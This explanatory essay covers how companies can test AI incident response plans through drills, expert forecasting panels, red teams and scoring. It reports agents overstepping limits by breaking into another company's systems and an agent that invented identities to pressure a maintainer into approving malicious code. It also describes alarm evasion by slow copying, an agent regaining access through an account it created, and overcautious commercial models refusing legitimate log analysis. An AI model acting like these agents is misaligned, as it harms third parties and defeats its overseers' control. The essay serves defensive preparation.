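OpenAI learned of its agents' role in the break-in partly because Hugging Face had investigated it independently. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service, and they called Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found OpenAI's server name and the same storage account in its own investigation.

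Until then, Hugging Face hadn't known whose model was behind the attack. In RAND's loss-of-control scenario, the participants learn after one week that AI agents are responsible. Hugging Face learned whose agents they were within about a week, but only because the agents' operator worked it out and called. Criminals running the same agents would not have called, so a facilitator who reveals the source of the attack in the second turn may be making the exercise easier for the defenders than a real attack would be.

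Hugging Face also ran into a problem that few facilitators would have thought to include. Its investigators first tried to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events with leading commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that they could run on their own machines, and did in hours what would usually have taken days. In a tabletop, using an AI model to analyze the logs would sound like one of the safer parts of the plan. Hugging Face's technical follow-up, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), describes the investigation in more detail.

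Both companies needed other outside help. Hugging Face hired forensic specialists and reported the break-in to law enforcement. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and worked with the developer of its software server to reproduce the flaws and check the fixes.

AISI depended on strangers to stop its agent, which had invented several identities to press the software project's maintainer to approve the malicious code. The maintainer refused, and SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that a student at the University of Texas at Dallas had warned the maintainer about it. AISI then needed GitHub, which hosts the project, to help remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

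In an exercise, White would have played the maintainer, the student and GitHub. A facilitator could reasonably have ruled that the maintainer approved the code, or that they rejected it at once. Knowing AISI's own defenses well would not have helped the facilitator decide.

### What a discussion can find without rulings

There is a good case for exercises that don't judge anything. They take little of the participants' time. RAND's last two hours and require no preparation. If the organizers never declare that a defense worked, they can't credit it wrongly. Many of these exercises also claim only to find gaps in plans, which people can often do by talking.

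OpenAI's changes after July support this. The company already had an incident response plan for AI safety, but the agents' behavior didn't fit neatly into its safety or security categories. OpenAI is now defining which behaviors staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who can decide to stop an activity, isolate a system, notify others or approve a restart. Staff could have found most of those gaps in a tabletop exercise by asking who would be in charge if a test agent broke into another company.

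The European officials had already found some of the same gaps. Shamir and colleagues report that without agreed thresholds for a crisis, participants spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. Participants also wanted better ways to get information from developers. The report came out on July 1, four days before OpenAI opened its first security incident. Four weeks later, AISI, which had helped develop the exercises, quickly stopped its own agents, though there is no evidence that the exercises were the reason.

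Discussion works best for gaps that someone in the room can recognize. If two managers each believe the other has the authority to revoke credentials, they will discover the problem as soon as they both speak. But Hugging Face could only have learned that commercial models would refuse its logs by trying the models, or from someone who had tried something similar. OpenAI had to search its systems to learn about the version of its model that it found on July 29.

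The word "tested" can hide that difference. CISA writes that its second exercise "tested a draft of the Playbook," meaning that participants tried out a document. A board member who reads that the company's own plan was "tested" may assume that someone carried out steps in it, such as revoking access.

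## How to test an AI incident response plan without taking its defenses on trust

A company can test its plan by carrying out much of it and treating each ruling on the rest as a forecast to check later. This takes seven steps. Nobody appears to have tried the whole procedure, and the support for its parts ranges from controlled experiments to argument alone.

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
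| 1. Mark each action in the plan as run, run on a copy, or judged | Established practice |
| 2. Run and time whatever the company can run | Established practice |
| 3. For the rest, collect odds and reasons from independent people before play | Experiments, but on other subjects |
| 4. Show Red the defenses, and keep the sponsor from umpiring | Experiments on showing Red; practitioners' advice on sponsors |
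| 5. Replay with each judged defense failing, and count the rulings behind each conclusion | Mostly argument |
| 6. Publish how the umpires ruled | Argument |
| 7. Score the odds when an answer arrives | Established practice in forecasting, apparently untried on exercise umpires |

The company in the credential example, whose AI agent needs 25 minutes to copy the customer database to an outside server, has a plan with six actions. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests similar ones for AI providers, such as revoking access, restricting what agents can do and returning to a model version known to be safe. All the company's results in this example are invented.

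### Step 1: Decide what to run

| Action | What the plan promises | How the company will test it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The engineer on duty answers an alarm within 5 minutes | Run |
| Approve | A manager authorizes the shutdown within 5 minutes | Run |
| Revoke | Staff revoke the agent's credentials within 10 minutes | Run on a copy, then once for real |
| Lock out | The agent has no other way back in | Judged |
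| Roll back | An earlier version of the model takes over within 2 hours | Run on a copy |
| Freeze | The firm hosting the outside server freezes it within an hour of a call | Judged |

The head of security had treated revoking the credentials and locking out the agent as one promise. The plan now lists them separately so that readers don't mistake a fast revocation for a lockout.

The company also has to agree on what counts as success before it tests anything. In the FedScoop commentary *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* (2026), Kathy Hsu points out that one team may count an alert as success while another expects containment. For this company, detection succeeds when the engineer answers the alarm, which may be long after the software sends it.

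Every action marked "judged" needs a stated reason. The company judges the lockout because it doesn't know what the agent has set up for itself, and it judges the freeze because the hosting firm isn't taking part. Either reason could change, so the company sets a date to reconsider each one.

Fire Engineering's *The Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* describes a national program in which American emergency services start with discussions and work up to full-scale exercises over several years, with each exercise building on the last. Full-scale exercises need the most support and close attention to safety, according to *Exercise Descriptions*, a course page from FEMA, the federal emergency agency. Starting small saves a department from paying for a full-scale exercise that stalls because nobody knew whom to call. The program is based on long experience, and there seem to be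 no trials comparing departments that followed it with departments that didn't.

### Step 2: Run it and put a clock on it

SANS, a cybersecurity training company, suggests asking how long it would take to change every credential, and when staff last did it "for real rather than on paper". It drew the question from a July 2026 break-in by an AI agent, in which alarms went off over a weekend but nobody on call received a page. SANS sells courses in these skills, but a team can ask the question without buying one.

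In the example, the company builds a copy of the database, fills it with fake records, and has a test program copy them to an outside server. The alarm, the engineer on duty and the managers are real. Staff know there will be drills this quarter but not when.

The first drill fails. Staff revoke the credentials in nine minutes, but the program's open session unexpectedly keeps working for another hour. The company changes the procedure so that revocation also closes open sessions, then repeats the drill to check that the change works. FedScoop recommends repeating the drill because a closed repair ticket shows only that someone did the work.

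After the fix, the company holds 20 drills at random hours. It stops the copying within 25 minutes in 14 of them, or 70 percent, though with so few drills the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46 to 88 percent. Most of the six failures happen at weekends, when a manager is slow to answer the phone. The median times for detection, approval and revocation are 4, 3 and 9 minutes, and their sum of 16 minutes doesn't reflect these delays.

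Drills can take less staff time than a tabletop exercise, although cost is the usual objection to running them. If each drill takes three people half an hour, 20 drills use 30 hours, less than a half-day tabletop for ten people. Building the copy takes extra work, but the company can reuse it to practice returning to the earlier model. The first attempt takes more than three hours because the old version expects an older database format, and the second takes 100 minutes.

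Testing on a copy can't reveal every problem. When the company revokes the real credentials once, early on a Sunday, the invoicing system also stops because it used the same key. The test missed this because nobody had included invoicing in the copy.

A more serious objection to live tests is that they can cause harm, and European banks have had to deal with it. Under EU law, significant banks must let hired attackers test systems that are in daily use, according to the legal news site Regulation Tomorrow. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out how to run such tests. Specialists first study which criminals or governments are likely to attack the bank, and the testers then imitate those attackers' methods. The bank's defenders don't know about the test; only a small control team does.

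The ECB acknowledges that a test could crash a critical system or lose, alter or expose data, and it tells banks to make sure beforehand that they can restore the affected systems from backups. Because the tests are expensive, a bank normally has one only every three years. These tests show that live testing is feasible even where an outage would be very damaging, but a small company without a supervisor or a large security budget should start by testing copies of its systems.

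Even these tests are partly staged. The bank and the authority agree on the scope in advance, and the testers have to obey the law. *ECB TIBER-EU Framework*, The Art of Service's summary of the requirements, says the organizers can give testers a "leg-up" if they get stuck. Suppose the testers fail to steal a password and the control team gives them one so that the test can continue. The control team has then ruled that a real attacker would have obtained it. That may be reasonable, since a criminal can spend a year trying to get one, but the company should record it as a ruling. The rest of the test shows only what happens after a password is stolen.

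The European tests also don't end in a pass or a fail. This probably makes banks more willing to expose weaknesses, but it means the program doesn't produce a failure rate like the one for guards at American nuclear plants.

### Step 3: Get odds from people who don't depend on the answer

The company can judge the lockout and the freeze only from opinions, so it collects those opinions carefully. It recruits an engineer from another department, two incident responders from outside firms, a researcher who studies AI agents, and a lawyer who often deals with hosting firms. None of them built the defenses or reports to the head of security.

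Exercises need questions that a later test could answer. The company asks how likely the agent is to stay locked out for 24 hours after staff revoke its known credentials, and how likely the hosting firm is to freeze the server within an hour of being called.

The panel follows the IDEA protocol, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Members study each question alone and write down their odds and reasons. They then see one another's answers, discuss them, and privately give a second estimate. The organizer combines the second estimates mathematically. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) explains that the discussion is for clearing up wording and sharing evidence. Members don't have to reach a consensus, so the record keeps their disagreements.

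In the first round, the panel members estimate the chance that the lockout works at 30, 50, 60, 90 and 95 percent. The member who said 95 had assumed that the agent can't create accounts. During the discussion, an engineer checks and finds that it can, so that member lowers the estimate to 70. The final median is 60 percent, with estimates ranging from 30 to 90. For the freeze, the final estimates are 10, 15, 20, 40 and 75 percent, with a median of 20.

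The written reasons were more useful here than the arithmetic. The median didn't change, but the company learned that its agent can create accounts.

Much of the evidence for the IDEA protocol comes from ecology. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people 14 questions about the near future of the Great Barrier Reef, such as how many turtles would be stranded. They randomly divided the participants into eight groups and later compared the estimates with the outcomes. After discussion, the pooled estimates of six of the eight groups were more accurate than those of three-quarters of the individuals. Of the 44 people who revised their best estimates, 36 became more accurate. The groups' ranges, which should have contained the right answer 80 percent of the time, did so 69 percent of the time before discussion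 and 77 percent after.

This error was measured against a known result, which is rare in research on judgment. But an AI agent, unlike a turtle, may study the people tracking it, and its hidden accounts lack the years of monitoring data available for the reef. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts used the same protocol to estimate how much AI would help criminals, each making 50 estimates for a single ransomware model. The study shows that the protocol is practical for such questions, but it doesn't show that the answers are right.

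Hemming and colleagues also found that neither years of experience nor people's ratings of their own knowledge predicted who would be accurate. In the 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that tests experts' accuracy directly. Alongside the real questions, experts answer "seed" questions from their own field, whose answers the organizer knows or will soon learn. For each question, they give a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90 percent of the time.

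If an expert gives 90 percent confidence ranges for ten seed questions, about one answer should fall outside its range. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, calculate that an expert whose ranges deserve that confidence has a 7 percent chance of missing three or more and a 0.2 percent chance of missing five or more. They reviewed 33 studies with about 320 experts and found only 87 experts whose ranges passed a conventional statistical test of this kind. Asking colleagues whom to trust doesn't help much, because in research the paper cites, experts' opinions of one another matched experience and publications but not performance.

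The company's drills can supply seed questions at no extra cost, provided the panel answers before the drills begin. Members give ranges for ten quantities, such as the slowest approval and the time needed to restore the earlier model. For one of the outside responders, five of the ten results fall outside the ranges given, so Cooke's method would give that person's odds almost no weight.

Weighting experts in this way seems to help. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, repeatedly calculated the weights from some of each study's seed questions and tested them on the rest. Combining the experts with these weights scored better than weighting them equally in 42 of 49 studies. Cooke has a stake in the result, but the data are public.

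The company should still be cautious about applying those weights to the lockout. Colson and Cooke advise choosing seed questions close to the real ones, but someone who is bad at guessing when managers answer the phone may know a great deal about AI agents. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, also note that judging people's skill at giving odds on yes-or-no events takes many more seed questions than judging their skill at estimating quantities. With ten questions and five people, the company keeps the simple median and publishes the seed results next to it.

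The median is convenient and keeps one extreme answer from deciding the outcome, but it isn't the most accurate method. Hanea and colleagues found that most of the other methods they tried did better than both the simple average and the median, though usually only slightly.

How experts' estimates are combined matters more for quantities. In one study that Cooke and colleagues describe, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their middle estimates was 533, and the true number was 200. Pooling each expert's full range and taking the middle of the result gave a figure close to 200. Across all the studies, averaging the middle estimates typically produced errors 46 percent larger than pooling the ranges with equal weights. So when the company wants to know how long something will take, it should ask for ranges and pool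 them.

A simulated panel of AI systems would cost less than outside experts. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which proposes such panels for estimating risk, cites earlier work in which AI ratings of scenarios matched human ratings moderately well but leaned positive. A panel with a similar bias could give defenses credit they don't deserve. Until someone has tested how accurately AI panels judge defenses, a company could use one to find arguments that its human panel has missed.

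### Step 4: Show Red the defenses, and move the sponsor

The red team should read the plan before attacking it, mainly because attackers who had studied 12 published AI defenses broke all of them.

In the example, the alarm sounds when an agent copies more than 1,000 records in an hour. A Red team that doesn't know the rule copies at full speed and sets off the alarm in all five attempts. After reading the rule, Red copies 900 records an hour, and the alarm doesn't sound in the next five attempts. The company then adds a limit on records per day. When Red repeats the slow copying five times, the new limit catches it every time, but only after Red has taken about 1 percent of the database. Red then gets to read the new rule too.

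This discovery limits what the earlier drills can show. Staff stopped 14 of 20 attacks by a program that copied at full speed, but a patient attacker would have faced no response until the company added the daily limit. The report on the exercise has to describe the attack along with the success rate.

Real intruders don't usually get the plan, so this test may give the attacker too much information. European practice partly supports that concern. The ECB strongly encourages banks to hire outside testers, partly because a bank's own testers already know how it detects attacks, which changes what the test measures. An outsider is a fair stand-in for an ordinary criminal, but an AI agent inside the company may well have read the alarm rules. The company can test both kinds of attacker on its copy and should report the results separately.

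The head of security, who is sponsoring this exercise, promised the ten-minute revocation and would be embarrassed if it failed. Downes-Martin and colleagues suggest having people in that position play Red. They also suggest giving an independent board real authority to review the whole exercise, from its assumptions to its rulings and final analysis.

The European bank tests have a similar safeguard. The authority appoints a test manager who isn't responsible for the result and can refuse to recognize a test because of foul play, gross negligence or a leak. The ECB also strongly encourages authorities to keep a bank's own supervisors off the team that oversees its test. But the bank still manages the test and proposes its scope, so the test is only partly independent.

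No experiment seems to have measured how much a sponsor's presence changes rulings. The advice comes from people who have seen a sponsor's presence change them, and it is easy to follow. In the example, an auditor from another firm serves as test manager. The head of security joins Red and immediately suggests attacking on a Sunday.

### Step 5: Let each judged defense fail

A facilitator who must choose one story will usually let the lockout either work or fail, and everyone will then plan around that choice. The company can play both. It first works out what its results imply together. The records stay safe if staff stop the copying in time (70 percent) and the agent stays out (60 percent), or if the hosting firm freezes the server (20 percent). If these are independent, the probability is

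0.7 × 0.6 + (1 − 0.42) × 0.2 = 0.54

or 54 percent. With the panel's lowest odds for both judged defenses, it would be 29 percent, and with the highest, 91 percent. The panel's spread is worth keeping for this reason, even though the spread among Epstein's AI umpires gave no warning of which rulings would change. Someone who reads only "54 percent" would never guess that members of the same panel could have supported such different conclusions.

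| Judged defense | Records safe if it fails | Records safe if it works |
|---|---|---|
| Lockout | 20% | 76% |
| Freeze | 42% | 100% |

Losing the lockout would hurt the company more than losing the freeze. A reliable freeze would help the most, but the company can't make an outside host's help desk answer, and an attacker can choose a host that ignores such calls. Finding and deleting accounts the agent has created is within the company's control, so the company should work on that first.

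The 100 percent figure is also suspect because it assumes that nobody downloads the records during the hour before the hosting firm freezes the server. The panel never gave odds on that assumption because nobody had noticed it was a ruling.

The company then replays the discussion, this time assuming the lockout fails. The agent returns through an account it created in March, and the staff discover that they have no list of such accounts and that nobody has the authority to shut down every agent at once. In the next replay, the freeze fails. The lawyer asks who will tell the customers, and two departments each say it is the other's job. The company needed to know about these gaps, however likely the lockout and the freeze are to fail.

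Asking the panel for odds doesn't reduce an exercise's training value, because the panel gives them before play. Replays take time, and players can't forget what happened the first time. That matters less for training than for measurement, since the replay lets staff practice a situation they would have skipped if the panel had ruled that the defense worked.

A plan with six judged defenses has 63 possible combinations of failures, which may be too many to replay. The company can instead replay each failure alone, which takes six replays, and add combined failures only for defenses that depend on the same thing, such as one administrator login.

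There is little evidence for letting defenses fail one at a time. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) rated which government capabilities various AI crises would require. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities they rated, none of which had a substitute, so a single gap would defeat the whole response. That is a good reason to test the failure of each defense separately. But the research team assigned the ratings itself, covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, and rated each at most twice. Mengesha and colleagues present the results as illustrations, and the ratings are themselves judgments, like the rulings in an exercise.

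After the replays, the company counts the rulings behind each conclusion, as Epstein recommends. "Staff stopped 14 of 20 fast attacks" depends on no rulings, and "The agent can't get back in" depends on one. "Nobody outside obtained the records" depends on as many as three, including the one that nobody noticed.

### Step 6: Publish how the umpires ruled

Epstein proposes that anyone who publishes results judged by AI also publish an eight-item statement. With small changes, the statement also works for human umpires.

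| Item | The company's entry |
|---|---|
| Method | Median of five written odds; each judged defense also replayed as a failure; "not sure" allowed, and nobody used it |
| Umpires | The five members' jobs and employers; for an AI umpire, the exact version, its settings and the software around it |
| Questions | Full wording, in the order the panel saw them |
| Agreement between umpires | 30 to 90 percent on the lockout; 10 to 75 percent on the freeze |
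| Share of the result that umpires decided | Two of six actions |
| Outside audit | One auditor reviewed both rulings and disputed the lockout |
| Rulings behind each conclusion | None, one and three |
| Repeat disagreement | A month later, the medians were 55 and 20 percent; neither crossed 50 |

The fifth item is easy to misread because umpires can affect the result by more than their share of the decisions. Umpires decided only two of the company's six actions, yet those two were enough to move the probability that the records stay safe from 29 to 91 percent. Epstein notes that if an umpire controls 15 percent of a score made by simple addition, replacing the umpire can change the score by at most 15 percent, but that limit doesn't apply to a response plan, which isn't a simple sum.

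Filling in the statement mostly means keeping records, and only the repeat disagreement requires new work. It is still easy to fall short. Epstein had to report in his own statement that he hadn't recorded the AI systems' exact versions or settings and had no human audit.

There is a good argument for publishing such statements, because readers can't discount a ruling they don't know about, but nobody has shown that publishing them makes umpires more accurate or readers more careful.

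The main objection to publishing the statement is that a list of weak defenses would help an attacker, but most of the statement doesn't reveal any. The company could publish the method, the number of rulings and the amount of disagreement, and show the questions and odds only to its board and insurer. It could model this on the European bank tests, where the lead test manager signs an attestation at the end that the test met the requirements, and authorities in other countries can rely on that test instead of ordering another.

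### Step 7: Score the odds

When a later test or a real incident supplies an answer, the company can work out how good the odds were. The usual measure is the Brier score, the mean of

(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Some researchers, including Hanea and colleagues, add up the errors for both possible outcomes, which doubles the score, so a published figure means little without its formula.

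Suppose that before the 20 drills began, the head of security gave each one a 90 percent chance of finishing within 25 minutes, and the panel's median estimate was 70 percent.

| Forecast for every drill | Score after 14 successes and 6 failures |
|---|---|
| 100% ("it works") | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 |

The head of security was right about most of the drills but scored no better than someone who had tossed a coin. A facilitator who ruled that the plan works would have scored worse. The score also rewards honesty, because a person who believes the chance is 70 percent can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so and a worse score of 0.30 by claiming certainty.

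Answers to the judged questions take longer. Six months after the exercise, the company puts an AI agent on the copy and tells it to keep its access by any means. After staff revoke its credentials, the agent logs back in through an account it had created. The panel had given the lockout a 60 percent chance of working, so its score is 0.6², or 0.36. The company also rents a server from the hosting firm, fills it with fake records and, with a manager's consent, reports it through the ordinary help desk. The freeze takes two days, and the panel's 20 percent forecast scores 0.04. The company had marked both actions as judged but eventually found a way to run them, at least in part.

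The panel's average score on these two questions is 0.20, but two questions are too few to judge anyone. A company would need dozens of answers, which for most companies means running exercises for years or sharing results with others. Comparing panels across companies is also risky because, as Hanea and colleagues warn, scores depend on how predictable the events are. If 90 percent of a company's defenses work, a panel that always says 90 percent will score 0.09 without knowing anything about any particular defense. If half the defenses work, a panel that knows just as little and always says 50 percent will score 0.25. For a fair comparison, two panels should therefore answer the same questions.

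Answers also go out of date. FedScoop points out that a new cloud service or a change in permissions can undo a defense that used to work. The company should date every forecast and record which version of the system it describes, or it may blame the panel for a forecast that was right until an engineer changed the system.

The company should also check rulings chosen at random, not only those that an incident exposes or that managers feel sure of. If it had 20 judged defenses, it could draw four by lot each year and find a way to run them. It should hold the draw after the panel has given its odds, so that nobody knows beforehand which forecasts will be checked.
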